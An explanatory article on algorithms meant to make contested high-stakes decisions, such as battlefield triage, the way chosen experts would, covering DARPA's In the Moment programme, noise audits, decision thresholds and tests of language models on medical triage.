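# Human-aligned decision algorithms for high-stakes choices on which experts disagree

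## Decisions on which competent experts disagree

A human-aligned decision algorithm is a computer program that makes choices as a particular trusted person or group would. Researchers develop these programs for high-stakes decisions on which competent experts disagree even when they have the same facts. Much of the recent work belongs to In the Moment, a research programme that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) set up in 2022. Its main subject is battlefield triage, which means deciding the order in which to treat casualties.

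A thief and the person who tried to stop him are both wounded, the thief more badly, and the only medic on the scene can treat just one of them first. Two experienced medics, Hall and Price, consider the case separately. Hall would treat the thief first because his injuries are worse, while Price would start with the other casualty because the thief caused the harm. Hall and Price are invented, but the casualties come from *ALIGN* (2025), a paper on steering the decisions of large language models (the systems behind chatbots). *ALIGN* uses triage as a test bed because it often has no single correct answer.

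Hall's position has some support in the First Geneva Convention, which lets only urgent medical reasons set the order of treatment for the wounded of armed forces. The disagreement is harder to resolve when the two casualties have comparable injuries and one belongs to the medic's own unit, because medical urgency no longer determines whom to treat first. Price treats the comrade, while Hall ignores the uniform and treats whoever is nearer. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) studied both kinds of choice in trials with military medics in October 2025, using DARPA's methods. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* gives attacker against victim as one example and a casualty from a similar military background as another.

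McVay, de Visser and colleagues call these two tendencies merit focus (how much someone ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation) and affiliation focus (how much someone ranks them by their closeness to the medic's own unit) in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. Both are decision attributes, which are measurable tendencies that differ between decision-makers. Price is high on both and Hall is low on both. They may still be equally competent medics, because key attributes influence an expert's decisions but are separate from competence, according to DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). Examples include a person's values and how much information they want before deciding.

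A contested decision is one on which competent, trusted experts still disagree and no agreed right answer exists. If two doctors disagree only until a blood test comes back, theirs is an ordinary disagreement about a fact, but Hall and Price have no test to wait for. Even the thief's death while Price treated the other casualty would not settle their disagreement, because Price knew the risk and chose that order anyway.

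Some answers are still unacceptable, even when experts disagree about the best one. Hall and Price would both object to a medic who treated an unhurt bystander first. DARPA usually describes such decisions as having no right answer, but McVay and colleagues refer to "multiple right answers", which seems the better phrase because it allows for wrong ones.

The same problem arises at a slower pace in kidney allocation, where several patients could use one donated organ and people disagree about how much waiting time, age or expected benefit should count. It also arises whenever a patient asks a language model for medical advice and good doctors would recommend different things.

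### Why counting errors does not work

Developers normally collect cases with correct answers (the ground truth), train a program to reproduce those answers, and count its errors on new cases. DARPA's solicitation to researchers, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), gives as examples ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tests. Both work as benchmarks because people agree on what the photographs show and what the sentences mean.

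Research on medical AI often grades answers against a key. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), a study of how far physicians rely on language models, marks every answer correct or incorrect this way. The key also determines what counts as misplaced trust. Over-reliance means relying on an incorrect answer and aversion means rejecting a correct one, so neither term has a meaning without a key.

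Applying the recipe to the thief requires someone to write down the correct answer, and if Hall writes it, Price's judgement counts as an error. A majority vote hardly helps. Suppose ten medics consider the case and six side with Hall. The vote counts the judgements of the other four as errors, although they are competent too, and a program that learns from the result cannot recover their view. A program that always treats the thief first will agree with a randomly chosen medic 60% of the time. That score may look poor, but no fixed answer can do better. More generally, if a share *p* of the experts prefers one of two options, the highest attainable agreement is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, which falls to one half when the experts are evenly split.

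DARPA also criticised standard practice for not accounting for change over time. Developers of self-driving cars can choose risk values in advance and build them into the simulation that trains the car. This may work for roads, where the rules stay much the same from day to day. In the launch announcement, DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), Matt Turek, the programme's first manager, argued that it will not work for combat, where a commander's intent changes from one scenario to the next. This would be a problem even if every expert agreed on today's answer.

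### Copying, inferring values and handing back

One response to disagreement is imitation, which means picking an expert and training an algorithm to reproduce that expert's decisions. Given enough of Hall's past choices, the algorithm recommends treating the thief first because Hall did so in similar cases. Nobody needs to know Hall's reasons, but the method is unreliable when a case resembles nothing in the record.

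In value learning, the developer instead uses the same choices to infer how a person weighs the considerations at stake, and the algorithm then acts on those weights. Hall's record might show that Hall gives heavy weight to injury and almost none to blame. The algorithm can use these estimated weights, called Hall's value profile, to decide cases with combinations of injury and blame that Hall never faced, provided that the developer has identified the considerations Hall uses.

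The algorithm can also defer the decision to a human. Deferral does not resolve the disagreement, because the choice may then depend on whether Hall or Price is on duty. It also takes time, and a medic with two bleeding casualties has little of it.

A developer could combine these approaches. A program could copy the experts on routine cases where they nearly always agree and apply inferred weights to unfamiliar ones. It could then hand back the cases in which Hall's and Price's weights favour different casualties.

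Any such design needs an alignment target, the value profile that its operators set for the algorithm to follow. The target may be Hall's profile, Price's, or one that represents a group. The choice of target matters for delegation, in which a human hands a decision to the algorithm (the reverse of deferral). Hall might delegate to a program with Hall's profile but refuse one with Price's, even though both programs have the same medical knowledge. DARPA set out to study whether people behave this way.

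### DARPA's In the Moment programme

DARPA announced the programme on 3 March 2022 and published the solicitation eleven days later. It defined difficult decisions as those where trusted decision-makers disagree, no right answer exists, and the choice involves uncertainty, time pressure, limited resources and conflicting values. This definition is narrower than "contested", because a kidney committee with a week to deliberate faces a contested decision without the time pressure.

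The long-term aim was software that could make such decisions "off the loop", with no human supervising each one. DARPA gave two examples. Soldiers with little medical training might rely on an algorithm modelled on a group of carefully chosen triage experts. The commander of a combat hospital, who would probably be held responsible for the algorithm's decisions, might tune it to match his or her own attributes before using it. The two planned phases followed the same order, with 24 months on triage in small units using algorithms aligned to a group, then 18 months on mass-casualty events using algorithms aligned to one individual.

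In June 2023 the agency named its teams, as DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) records.

| Task | Teams |
|---|---|
| Identify and measure the attributes of human decision-makers | Raytheon BBN Technologies; Soar Technology |
| Build algorithms that match those attributes | Kitware; Parallax Advanced Research |
| Design and run the evaluation | CACI International |
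| Policy, law and ethics | University of Maryland Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security; Institute for Defense Analyses |

The solicitation barred any organisation from running the evaluation while also doing either of the first two jobs in the table. This safeguard is sensible but leaves a gap, because the teams that build the aligned algorithms also supply the baseline algorithms that evaluators compare them against. The baselines are versions with no knowledge of human attributes. Turek expected the algorithms to need methods that do not depend mainly on training data, because he thought data-driven methods were too brittle for triage. That view counts against plain imitation, and the programme's teams later built decision-makers that people can set to different values.

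DARPA wanted to increase trust, defined as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to an algorithm. AI researchers usually tie trust to technical performance, such as error rates. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) instead ties it to human characteristics, such as risk tolerance, rule following, expertise and values. The hypothesis is that people will delegate more readily to an algorithm that shares their attributes.

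In the planned test, triage professionals read the decisions of an aligned algorithm, a baseline algorithm and an experienced human, without knowing which is which, and say to whom they would delegate. The target for the first phase was a 60% preference for the aligned algorithm over the baseline. For the second phase, the solicitation gives 85% in its list of metrics but 80% in its running text; Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* gives 85%. DARPA also set targets for the correlation between people's self-reported trust and the alignment score, a number notionally between 0 and 1 that measures how closely an algorithm's attributes match those of trusted humans. The correlation was to reach 0.3 and later 0.5. The programme has since tested these goals in experiments with medics.

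Willingness to delegate is useful to measure because researchers can observe it where they cannot observe correctness. But people may be willing for bad reasons. A medic with a bad habit, for example, might happily delegate to a program that has the same one. DARPA's *When Should Machines Decide?* (2024), the page for a podcast episode about the programme, describes the goal as AI that people are "willing to trust" without being "foolish to do so". A delegation preference measures whether people are willing to trust the AI, but not whether they would be foolish to do so.

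The solicitation also excluded any approach that needs a human to make the difficult decisions, either during evaluation or in use. In the Moment is therefore a study of delegation and provides little information about deferral. Turek said in 2023 that he expected the work to also support semi-automated systems, in which a human can override the algorithm. But an override is a weaker protection than deferral, because the human has to notice which decisions need review.

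Patrick Shafto was running the programme by October 2024. Its second phase began in April 2025 and, according to Kitware, included cyber security, where defenders trade off the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system. For example, taking a hacked service offline protects its data but cuts off the people who depend on it. The current programme page, DARPA's *In the Moment*, emphasises alignment to individuals and adds the goal of a theory that predicts delegation across domains. The page uses "super intelligence" throughout to mean AI. A September 2026 executive order made this the federal government's preferred term (Compton 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

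### The analogy with medical imaging

DARPA took its idea for evaluation from radiology. Radiologists often disagree about where an organ or tumour ends on a scan, so a program that outlines one has no true outline to match. Researchers instead compare the program's outlines with the range of outlines that human experts draw. If the program's outlines fall within that range over many trials, they call its performance comparable to that of humans.

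*Statistical framework for validation without ground truth of choroidal thickness changes detection* gives one exact version of the test, for scans of the choroid, a layer of blood vessels behind the retina. A method counts as equal to a group of experts if it agrees with each of them at least as often as they agree among themselves. If the experts agree with one another on 80% of scans, the method has to agree with each expert on at least 80%. This threshold falls as the experts' disagreement grows, so a pass means less on the images that divide them most.

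In the Moment makes this comparison using attributes instead of outlines. Trusted humans answer questions about difficult scenarios, and each person's answers determine a point in a space whose axes are attributes. One axis might run from risk-averse to risk-seeking, and another from seeking the best option to accepting one that is good enough. The algorithm answers the same questions and also gets a point. A point well inside the cluster of human points indicates good alignment, while one at the edge indicates poor alignment.

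The analogy holds less well for what the experts disagree about. An organ has an edge, even if nobody can see it clearly. The choroid study assumes that each expert has a "mental" ground truth, which the tracings reflect. *Large scale crowdsourced radiotherapy segmentations across a variety of cancer anatomic sites* combines several people's outlines into an estimate of a single "true" outline, using a standard method called STAPLE. That is reasonable for organs, where a line midway between two radiologists' lines may well be better than either.

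There is no hidden edge to estimate between Hall and Price. If half the medics cluster near Hall and half near Price, the average profile matches none of them. DARPA seems to have foreseen this, since it asked the teams to explain how their scores would handle several clusters and set the largest cluster, not the average, as the target for the first phase. But an algorithm aligned to the largest cluster leaves Price out whenever Price belongs to a smaller one, which brings back majority rule in another form. The majority could also be tiny, because DARPA expected the evaluators' pool of trusted experts to number perhaps three to five people.

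## Finding out what the experts disagree about

Before developers can align an algorithm with Hall or Price, they need to know why the two medics differ. The medics may disagree about blame, but they might also have ranked the same casualties differently because one was exhausted, only one had taken the casualties' blood pressure, or one is worse at judging wounds. Developers couldn't tell which reason applied from the rankings alone.

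Each of these reasons calls for a different remedy. Exhaustion causes chance variation, meaning that the same medic might have chosen differently an hour later. Developers can reduce this variation by repeating the question and averaging the answers. If the medics have different information, sharing the blood pressure reading is better than averaging, which mixes the better-informed answer with the worse one. A difference in skill calls for training, or for giving more weight to the medic with the better record. None of these remedies would remove a difference in values, because Hall could be well rested, fully informed and excellent at judging wounds, and still ignore blame.

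Differences in values are the only disagreements that might be worth preserving in an algorithm, and some of them are not. A medic may consistently prefer to treat foreigners last, but no hospital should build that preference into its software.

### The noise audit

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) define noise as unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be identical. They propose measuring it with a noise audit, in which many judges assess the same cases and the auditor calculates how widely their answers vary.

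A noise audit can be used for contested decisions because it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman explains that mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. Bias is the average error, so calculating it requires the correct answer, but noise can be calculated from the answers alone because it is their scatter around their own average.

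Even professionals can disagree widely. In a 1981 study, 208 US federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 cases (Simple Justice, *the sound of uniqueness*, 2021, a law blog post about the book *Noise*). Sibony and Sunstein, in their own summary of *Noise*, put the average sentence at seven years and the difference between two randomly chosen judges at 3.5 years. Judges may take less care over short written cases than over real ones, so Uhl and Pickett, in *Noise in judicial decision‐making*, used a Polish judicial exam. The 232 candidates, whose careers depended partly on the result, had 390 minutes to sentence one defendant from a court file of over 100 pages. Some still proposed a small fine and others a long prison term.

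The Polish exam cannot show why the candidates differed, because with a single case a candidate who is harsh on everyone looks just like one who is harsh on this kind of offender. An audit with several cases, each judged twice, can split the variance:

system noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Level noise is the difference between the judges' overall averages. Stable pattern noise is the lasting difference in how they respond to particular cases, and occasion noise is the change in one judge's answer to the same case from one day to another. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the scheme to cancer radiotherapy, illustrates level noise with an oncologist who consistently outlines larger areas for treatment than a colleague does.

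Suppose Hall and Price rate the priority of the thief and the other casualty from 0 to 10, and repeat the exercise a month later.

| | Thief | Other casualty | Medic's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 9, then 7 | 5, then 3 | 6 |
| Price | 3, then 1 | 7, then 5 | 4 |

The overall average is 5, and so is the average for each casualty. Each medic's own average lies 1 point from it, so the level variance is 1. If level were the only difference, Hall would average 6 for both casualties and Price would average 4 for both. In fact Hall averages 8 for the thief and 4 for the other casualty, while Price averages 2 and 6. Each of these four figures is off by 2 points, which makes the stable pattern variance 2² = 4. Finally, every single rating lies 1 point from that medic's average for that casualty, so the occasion variance is 1. The total is 6. The direct calculation agrees: the four ratings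 of the thief have a variance of 10, the four ratings of the other casualty have a variance of 2, and the average of the two is 6. (A real audit needs more medics, and a correction for the occasion noise that remains in an average of two ratings.)

The level noise is harmless here. Hall's ratings average two points higher than Price's, but adding the same amount to all of a medic's ratings doesn't change the order of that medic's queue. Level noise would matter in a courtroom, where the same difference between two judges might add two years to a prison sentence.

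The stable pattern accounts for two thirds of the variance in this example. Sibony and Sunstein think pattern noise is often the largest part in practice too, and write that it reflects "the values, preferences, and tastes of individuals". They regard it as a liability wherever people expect consistency, which is reasonable for a court. For a contested decision, though, it may contain what the developer wants to keep. The audit measures the size of the pattern but doesn't explain it. The numbers in the table could be the same if Price had no view about blame and had misjudged the thief's wounds.

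### The threshold for acting

In many medical disagreements about values, experts weigh two possible errors differently. For example, a doctor deciding whether to send a patient to the emergency department risks either an unnecessary visit or a missed emergency. The cost ratio, *r*, is how many times worse the doctor considers the missed emergency than the unnecessary visit.

Let an unnecessary referral cost 1, a missed emergency cost *r*, and a correct decision cost nothing. If the probability of an emergency is *p*, referring the patient is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is 1 − *p*. Not referring is a mistake with probability *p* and has an expected cost of *rp*. Referral is the cheaper choice when *rp* > 1 − *p*, which rearranges to

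*p* > 1/(1 + *r*)

Suppose two doctors agree that a patient has a 30% chance of an emergency. The first has a cost ratio of 5 and therefore a threshold of 1/6, or about 17%. Referral has an expected cost of 0.7 and waiting has an expected cost of 1.5, so the first doctor sends the patient to hospital. The second has a cost ratio of 1 and a threshold of 50%. The expected cost of referral is still 0.7, but the expected cost of waiting is only 0.3, so the second doctor keeps the patient at home.

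A further test could get the doctors to agree about this patient if it moved the probability below 17% or above 50%, but they would disagree again about the next patient whose probability was 30%.

The formula can also be used to infer a cost ratio from a doctor's decisions. A doctor who starts referring patients at a probability *t* behaves as if *r* = (1 − *t*)/*t*, so a threshold of 10% implies a cost ratio of 9. In a noise audit, differences in cost ratio would often appear as level noise, because a doctor with a high cost ratio refers more patients of every kind. Looking for differences in values only in the stable pattern could therefore miss them.

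### Skill and beliefs that look like values

Inferring a doctor's values from their referral rate can mislead, because the rate also depends on diagnostic skill. Suppose one patient in five has an emergency, and two doctors both consider a missed emergency five times as bad as an unnecessary referral. Each should then refer any patient whose chance of an emergency is above about 17%. The skilled doctor can tell exactly who is ill and refers only those 20% of patients. The unskilled doctor cannot tell patients apart, so he gives each a 20% chance and refers them all. Anyone who saw only the referral rates would conclude that the unskilled doctor was far more cautious, although both doctors have the same values.

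Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) argue in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* that standard analyses make this kind of mistake by assuming that decision-makers differ only in their preferences. Their method relies on quasi-random assignment, where chance largely determines which radiologist reads which patient's X-ray. Every radiologist then sees a similar mix of patients, so the researchers can compare how often each one diagnoses pneumonia and how often each one misses it.

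Suppose three radiologists each read 1,000 X-rays, of which 100 come from patients with pneumonia. Radiologist A diagnoses pneumonia in 120 patients and misses 20 cases, so 40 of the diagnoses are false alarms. B diagnoses 80 and misses 30, with 10 false alarms. C diagnoses 150 and misses 35, with 85 false alarms. A and B may be equally skilled but weigh the two kinds of error differently, since A misses fewer cases and B raises fewer false alarms. C is less skilled than A, because C makes more errors of both kinds, and nobody with A's skill would choose those results however they weighed missed cases against false alarms.

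In data on more than 4 million potential cases of pneumonia, differences in skill accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases, according to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. Preference therefore cannot be the main reason some radiologists miss more pneumonia than others, though it may matter more for how often they diagnose it.

The method has limits. Chan and colleagues describe skill and preference as "partially identified", which means that the data rule out some combinations of the two but leave more than one possible. Researchers must also eventually find out who had pneumonia, so they could not use the method on Hall and Price, whose disagreement no later diagnosis can settle.

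Skilled doctors can also hold mistaken beliefs. In *Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences*, Cutler, Skinner and colleagues (2019) described the same patients to 598 cardiologists and 967 primary care doctors, so that all the doctors had the same information. The key cases involved heart failure so severe that the patient had symptoms even at rest. "Comforters" were doctors who would usually discuss palliative care. About a quarter of the doctors were "cowboys", who consistently recommended more intensive treatment than guidelines supported. For one 75-year-old patient, 62% of the cardiologists would usually have recommended an implanted defibrillator, although the guidelines explicitly advised against it.

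These answers predicted actual spending. Across 74 US regions, the local shares of cowboys and comforters explained 36% of the variation in what Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, spent on patients in their last two years of life. Adding how often doctors scheduled routine follow-up visits raised this to over 60%, whereas patients' preferences alone explained only 20%. Cutler and colleagues estimate that end-of-life spending would fall by 35%, and spending after heart attacks by 12%, if no doctors were cowboys, all were comforters and all followed the guidelines on follow-up. They acknowledge that the calculation is conjectural, and it covers only one type of Medicare insurance in the regions they surveyed.

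Among 560,392 heart attack patients, the local share of cowboys did not predict survival after one year, which is evidence against the explanation that cowboys treated more because they were better at it. Money and the organisation of the practice explained little of who became a cowboy. Cutler and colleagues attribute the remaining difference between doctors to their beliefs about which treatments work.

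They use "beliefs" for whatever remained after accounting for finances and organisation, so the term could include values, such as how much discomfort another month of life is worth. But to the extent that cowboys are wrong about what a defibrillator does, the decision isn't contested, because evidence can correct them. An algorithm aligned to a cowboy would repeat the error.

### The triage test of ChatGPT Health

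Language models raise the same problem. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that advises people on how urgently they need a doctor. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and whether friends or family had played down the symptoms. Three physicians had assigned the appropriate level of urgency.

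The service failed to send 33 of 64 emergencies (52%) to the emergency department, recommending seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead. The evidence is narrow, because all 64 were versions of four cases, which covered only asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In a supplementary test of textbook emergencies such as stroke, the service missed none.

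Some of the variation came from how much information the service had. When a young man with a sore throat reported only symptoms, it told him to see a doctor in 13 of 16 versions, but when he added normal test results, it told him to stay at home in all 16. Objective findings did not clearly help in emergencies, where the failure rate was 47% without them and 56% with them, a difference small enough to be chance. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) ran the same cases on a tool for physicians, and the extra data cut missed emergencies from 25% to zero.

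Ramaswamy and colleagues' result looks like a lack of skill. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) considered another explanation in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, that the model recognises most emergencies but behaves as if avoiding unnecessary referrals were very important. They tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each at three levels of reasoning.

For each case, they asked the model how likely the patient was to need emergency care, without mentioning costs, and, in a separate query, whether the patient should go to the emergency department. They then fitted a curve relating the yes-or-no decisions to the stated probabilities, found the probability at which the model switched from no to yes, and converted this threshold into a cost ratio. A single threshold generally reproduced 80% to 100% of a model's decisions. Finally, they repeated the decision query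 with seven cost ratios stated in plain language, from 1:100 to 100:1, and checked whether the recovered ratio changed to match.

The models distinguished emergencies from other cases well. Given one of each at random, they assigned the emergency a higher probability 95% to 99% of the time. This analysis excluded cases for which the physicians had accepted two levels of urgency. ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of the emergencies and wrongly referred about 10% of the other patients. When no cost ratio was stated, the newer models in the main comparison caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies and wrongly referred 12% to 28% of the other patients.

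Stating a cost ratio changed the decisions, though not equally well in every model:

| Models | Response to a stated cost ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning switched on | Followed it closely over most of the range |
| GPT-5.4 with minimal reasoning | Also followed it |
| GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek models without reasoning | Barely moved |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | Moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios |

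GPT-5-mini reportedly powers ChatGPT Health. When Yamin and colleagues told its reasoning version that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. They conclude that an implicit preference against referral explains much of the reported failure.

Unnecessary referrals did not increase, which is hard to reconcile with this conclusion. Changing a cost ratio trades one error for the other, so catching more emergencies should also produce more false alarms. If a change catches more emergencies without adding false alarms, something besides the cost ratio was probably wrong. Yamin and colleagues concede part of this. Even at the same false alarm rate, ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow, and they suggest that the product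 may not follow any single consistent cost ratio. They also could not test the product, because the version in the original study is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions or safeguards. Their evidence is therefore much stronger for language models in general than for ChatGPT Health.

When nobody stated a cost ratio, models followed defaults that differed between models and changed with the level of reasoning. A hospital that installs a model without setting a ratio therefore can't easily predict which one the model will follow. Yamin and colleagues argue that no single ratio is correct for everyone, since a crowded city hospital and a remote clinic may reasonably want different ones.

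A recovered cost ratio is reliable only if the model's probabilities are well calibrated, and most of the models' were not. Suppose a model refers patients once its stated probability of an emergency passes 17%, which implies a cost ratio of 5. If half the patients at that point actually have emergencies, a doctor with accurate probabilities would need a cost ratio of only 1 to start referring at the same point. Poor calibration may explain why all the recovered defaults favoured safety even though ChatGPT Health's decisions leaned strongly the other way, or the difference may come from ChatGPT Health's undisclosed instructions.

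Yamin and colleagues propose that a hospital review a sample of its own cases, choose a target cost ratio, and set the threshold on the model's probabilities that gives the lowest weighted cost. This corrects for consistent miscalibration, but someone has to label the cases. In a second analysis, the researchers counted 640 case versions as emergencies, including 448 for which physicians were unsure whether the patient needed the emergency department or a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Labelling all of those 448 as emergencies is itself a cautious value judgement, made before anyone measures the value judgement implicit in the model's decisions.

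The answer format also affects the results. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the four emergency cases to six other models. The models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt, which required a letter from A to D, and 50% of the time when they answered a rewritten version in their own words. Every failure in the free-text answers was advice to see a doctor the same day, which the graders counted as "within 24 to 48 hours". In a separate asthma test, three models did better in free text, scoring 100% compared with between 0% and 24% with letters. Yamin and colleagues required a yes or no, so their cost ratios may partly reflect that format.

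### Telling the sources apart

A practitioner with a panel of disagreeing experts can run a few checks before treating the disagreement as one of values.

| Check | Result | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Give an expert the same case again some weeks later | The answer changes | Chance |
| Give all the experts the same file, and add whatever they ask for | The disagreement shrinks | Information |
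| Ask for probabilities, and score them on cases with known outcomes | One expert is less accurate, or makes more errors of both kinds | Skill |
| Compare experts who give the same probabilities | They still choose differently, and do so consistently | Values |

An expert's confidence is not a useful sign of whether other experts agree. Cutler and colleagues cite earlier research in which doctors and nurses were sure of the right treatment for a particular patient even when their profession had reached no consensus.

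The check for values is also the weakest of the four, because it relies on elimination. It attributes any disagreement that the other checks miss to values, just as Cutler and colleagues' study attributed the remainder to beliefs. The sources of disagreement are also not independent. A medic whose values make them more cautious may take more measurements before deciding, and so have better information. Giving everyone the same file would hide that difference in values.

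The practitioner could ask Hall and Price how likely each casualty is to die while the medic treats the other. If they give similar figures, they probably disagree about blame. If Price gives a much lower figure for the thief than Hall does, Price may have misread the thief's wounds. But Price may also be underestimating the danger because Price would rather treat the thief second, and the practitioner cannot tell from the figures alone whether they reflect a mistake about the wounds or a judgement about the man.

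## Collecting expert judgements

To find out how Hall, a medic, weighs injury against blame, a developer could study the casualties Hall has treated or ask Hall about invented ones. The real cases have the advantage that Hall decided them with lives at stake. But a record normally shows only one medic's choice, so it doesn't show what another medic, Price, would have done with the same casualties. It also omits anything Hall noticed that nobody wrote down. If every thief Hall treated was more badly injured than the other casualty, the record can't show whether Hall ignores blame or has never had a case in which blame would have changed the decision.

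With invented cases, the developer can show every expert the same casualties, change one detail at a time and repeat the questions a month later. But the answers have no consequences, and experts may choose differently when treating real casualties. Most research on collecting moral judgements for algorithms uses invented cases, and much of it asks members of the public instead of clinicians.

### Comparisons and ratings

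The developer can ask experts to choose between two patients or to rate each one. People use rating scales very differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which concerns aesthetic judgements, one rater's scores averaged 2.30 out of 5 and another's 3.65, and the share of scores at the ends of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. Raters who compared pairs produced rankings closer to the consensus. Comparisons were also quicker in *JudgmentBench* (2026), which tested both formats on outputs of different quality. They took a median of 1.92 minutes, against 4.73 for scoring with a rubric, and were better at identifying quality.

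Asking experts to compare two cases removes level noise. Comparisons work for ordering a queue but not for deciding whether to act, because two doctors can agree on which patient is more likely to have an emergency while one refers both patients and the other refers neither. To learn a cost ratio, the developer has to ask doctors about one patient at a time.

A third format is matching, in which the expert fills in a missing number to make two patients equally deserving. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) suggests this format because it may show directly where a person's choice would switch. The formats can give different results, since people sometimes choose one option and then rate the other higher.

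Some values concern how a program decides across many cases, so questions about single cases can miss them. Suppose Hall wants a program to treat enemy casualties first about as often as friendly ones. Whether this favours the enemy casualty in today's question depends on what the program does in all the other cases, which the question leaves out. Flanigan and Si (2026) show mathematically in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that no number of single-case comparisons can reveal that the most extreme values of this kind exist. To find them, the developer would have to ask about the whole rule, perhaps by showing Hall whom it would treat first in a hundred cases.

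### Which details to show

An algorithm can only learn weights for details that the experts saw. But showing experts more details makes each question harder and encourages them to use ones that a hospital might not want an algorithm to consider, such as a patient's criminal record.

People can also interpret the same detail differently. In Keswani and colleagues' interviews about kidney allocation, some participants treated years on the waiting list as a sign of urgency, some as a measure of suffering, and others as a place in a queue. All of them might favour the patient who has waited longer, but they could disagree about a patient who has waited nine years in fairly good health.

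When a case description leaves out a detail, a participant may also guess it differently each time and so give different answers without any change in values. Several participants wanted more information about the patients.

### How many questions to ask

Many people don't finish long surveys. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked for 600 answers over ten sessions, and only 29 of the 82 people in their larger study gave them all.

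Active learning is one way to ask fewer questions. A program chooses each question based on earlier answers, usually picking cases it cannot yet predict. According to *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), how well this works depends on assumptions about how stable people's preferences are and how noisy their answers are. Those assumptions matter most for close calls, which Boerstler and colleagues describe as both the most informative questions and the ones people answer least consistently.

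*Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes a different approach, developed for In the Moment by a team from Soar Technology (SoarTech) and the University of Massachusetts Lowell. Participants first take psychometric tests, which measure lasting traits such as risk aversion and deference to rules. They then answer scenario questions, called probes, that each target one decision attribute, such as how strongly a medic prioritises saving the largest number of lives. In one probe for this attribute, the medic sees two casualties and picks one of five courses of action. High scorers favour casualties who are likely to survive, while low scorers go to the most critical.

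Preliminary analyses suggested that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 probes per person for each scenario. The team asked fewer and smoothed the answers into a probability distribution, using a method called kernel density estimation. It places a small bump on the score of each answer and averages the bumps:

*f*(*x*) = (1/*nh*) Σ *K*((*x* − *x*ᵢ)/*h*)

Here *n* is the number of answers, *x*ᵢ is the score of answer *i*, *K* is the shape of the bump and *h* is its width. The curve keeps information that an average loses. A medic who scores 0.5 on every probe has the same average as one who scores 0 on half and 1 on the rest, but the first medic's curve has one peak in the middle and the second's has a peak at each end. When the team tried single numbers as alignment targets, even algorithms designed to match a target typically scored only 0.3 to 0.5 out of 1. Distributions separated good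 matches from bad ones more clearly.

Smoothing can't replace the missing answers. With few answers, the curve depends heavily on the chosen smoothing width, and Cohn and colleagues found that about 12 probes per attribute were too few for a detailed curve. The curve also can't show why a medic's scores vary. The medic whose curve has two peaks may be responding to real differences between the cases, or may answer the same case differently from day to day. Distinguishing these explanations would require repeating the same probes with that medic.

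In a trial with 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, participants often found the scenarios too unclear to apply their usual strategy, so the team gave each casualty a standard injury severity score. The team also replaced the fixed scores for each possible answer, which were based on expert opinion, with estimates of how likely people at each level of an attribute are to choose that answer. These estimates come from a larger calibration group that answers both simple trade-off questions and the realistic scenarios.

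Suppose 80% of people who strongly prioritise saving the most lives choose a certain answer, but only 30% of other people do. If a new medic gives that answer, the odds that they belong to the first group are multiplied by 8/3. Six such answers multiply the odds by about 360 if they are independent, so a handful of probes could be enough to identify the medic's group. This works only if the new medic understands the questions in the same way as the calibration group did. In the team's experiments, the recalculated profiles predicted participants' trust better than the fixed scores had.

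### Allowing experts to be undecided

Forcing experts to choose hides cases in which they have no preference or can't settle on one. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups of people about 15 pairs of kidney patients. The 60 people in one group had to choose a patient from each pair. The 62 in the other could flip a coin instead, and did so in 275 of their 930 answers.

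Researchers often assume that people are undecided only when the options are about equally good, in which case each coin flip should count as half a vote for each patient. The votes don't fit that assumption:

| Group and method of counting | Share of votes for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Forced to choose | 83% |
| Coin flip allowed, flips split equally | 77% |
| Coin flip allowed, flips discarded | 89% |

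If the two groups were otherwise alike, the people who flipped a coin would have chosen the more popular patient about 71% of the time when forced to choose. Many of them evidently leaned towards one patient but preferred not to act on that leaning.

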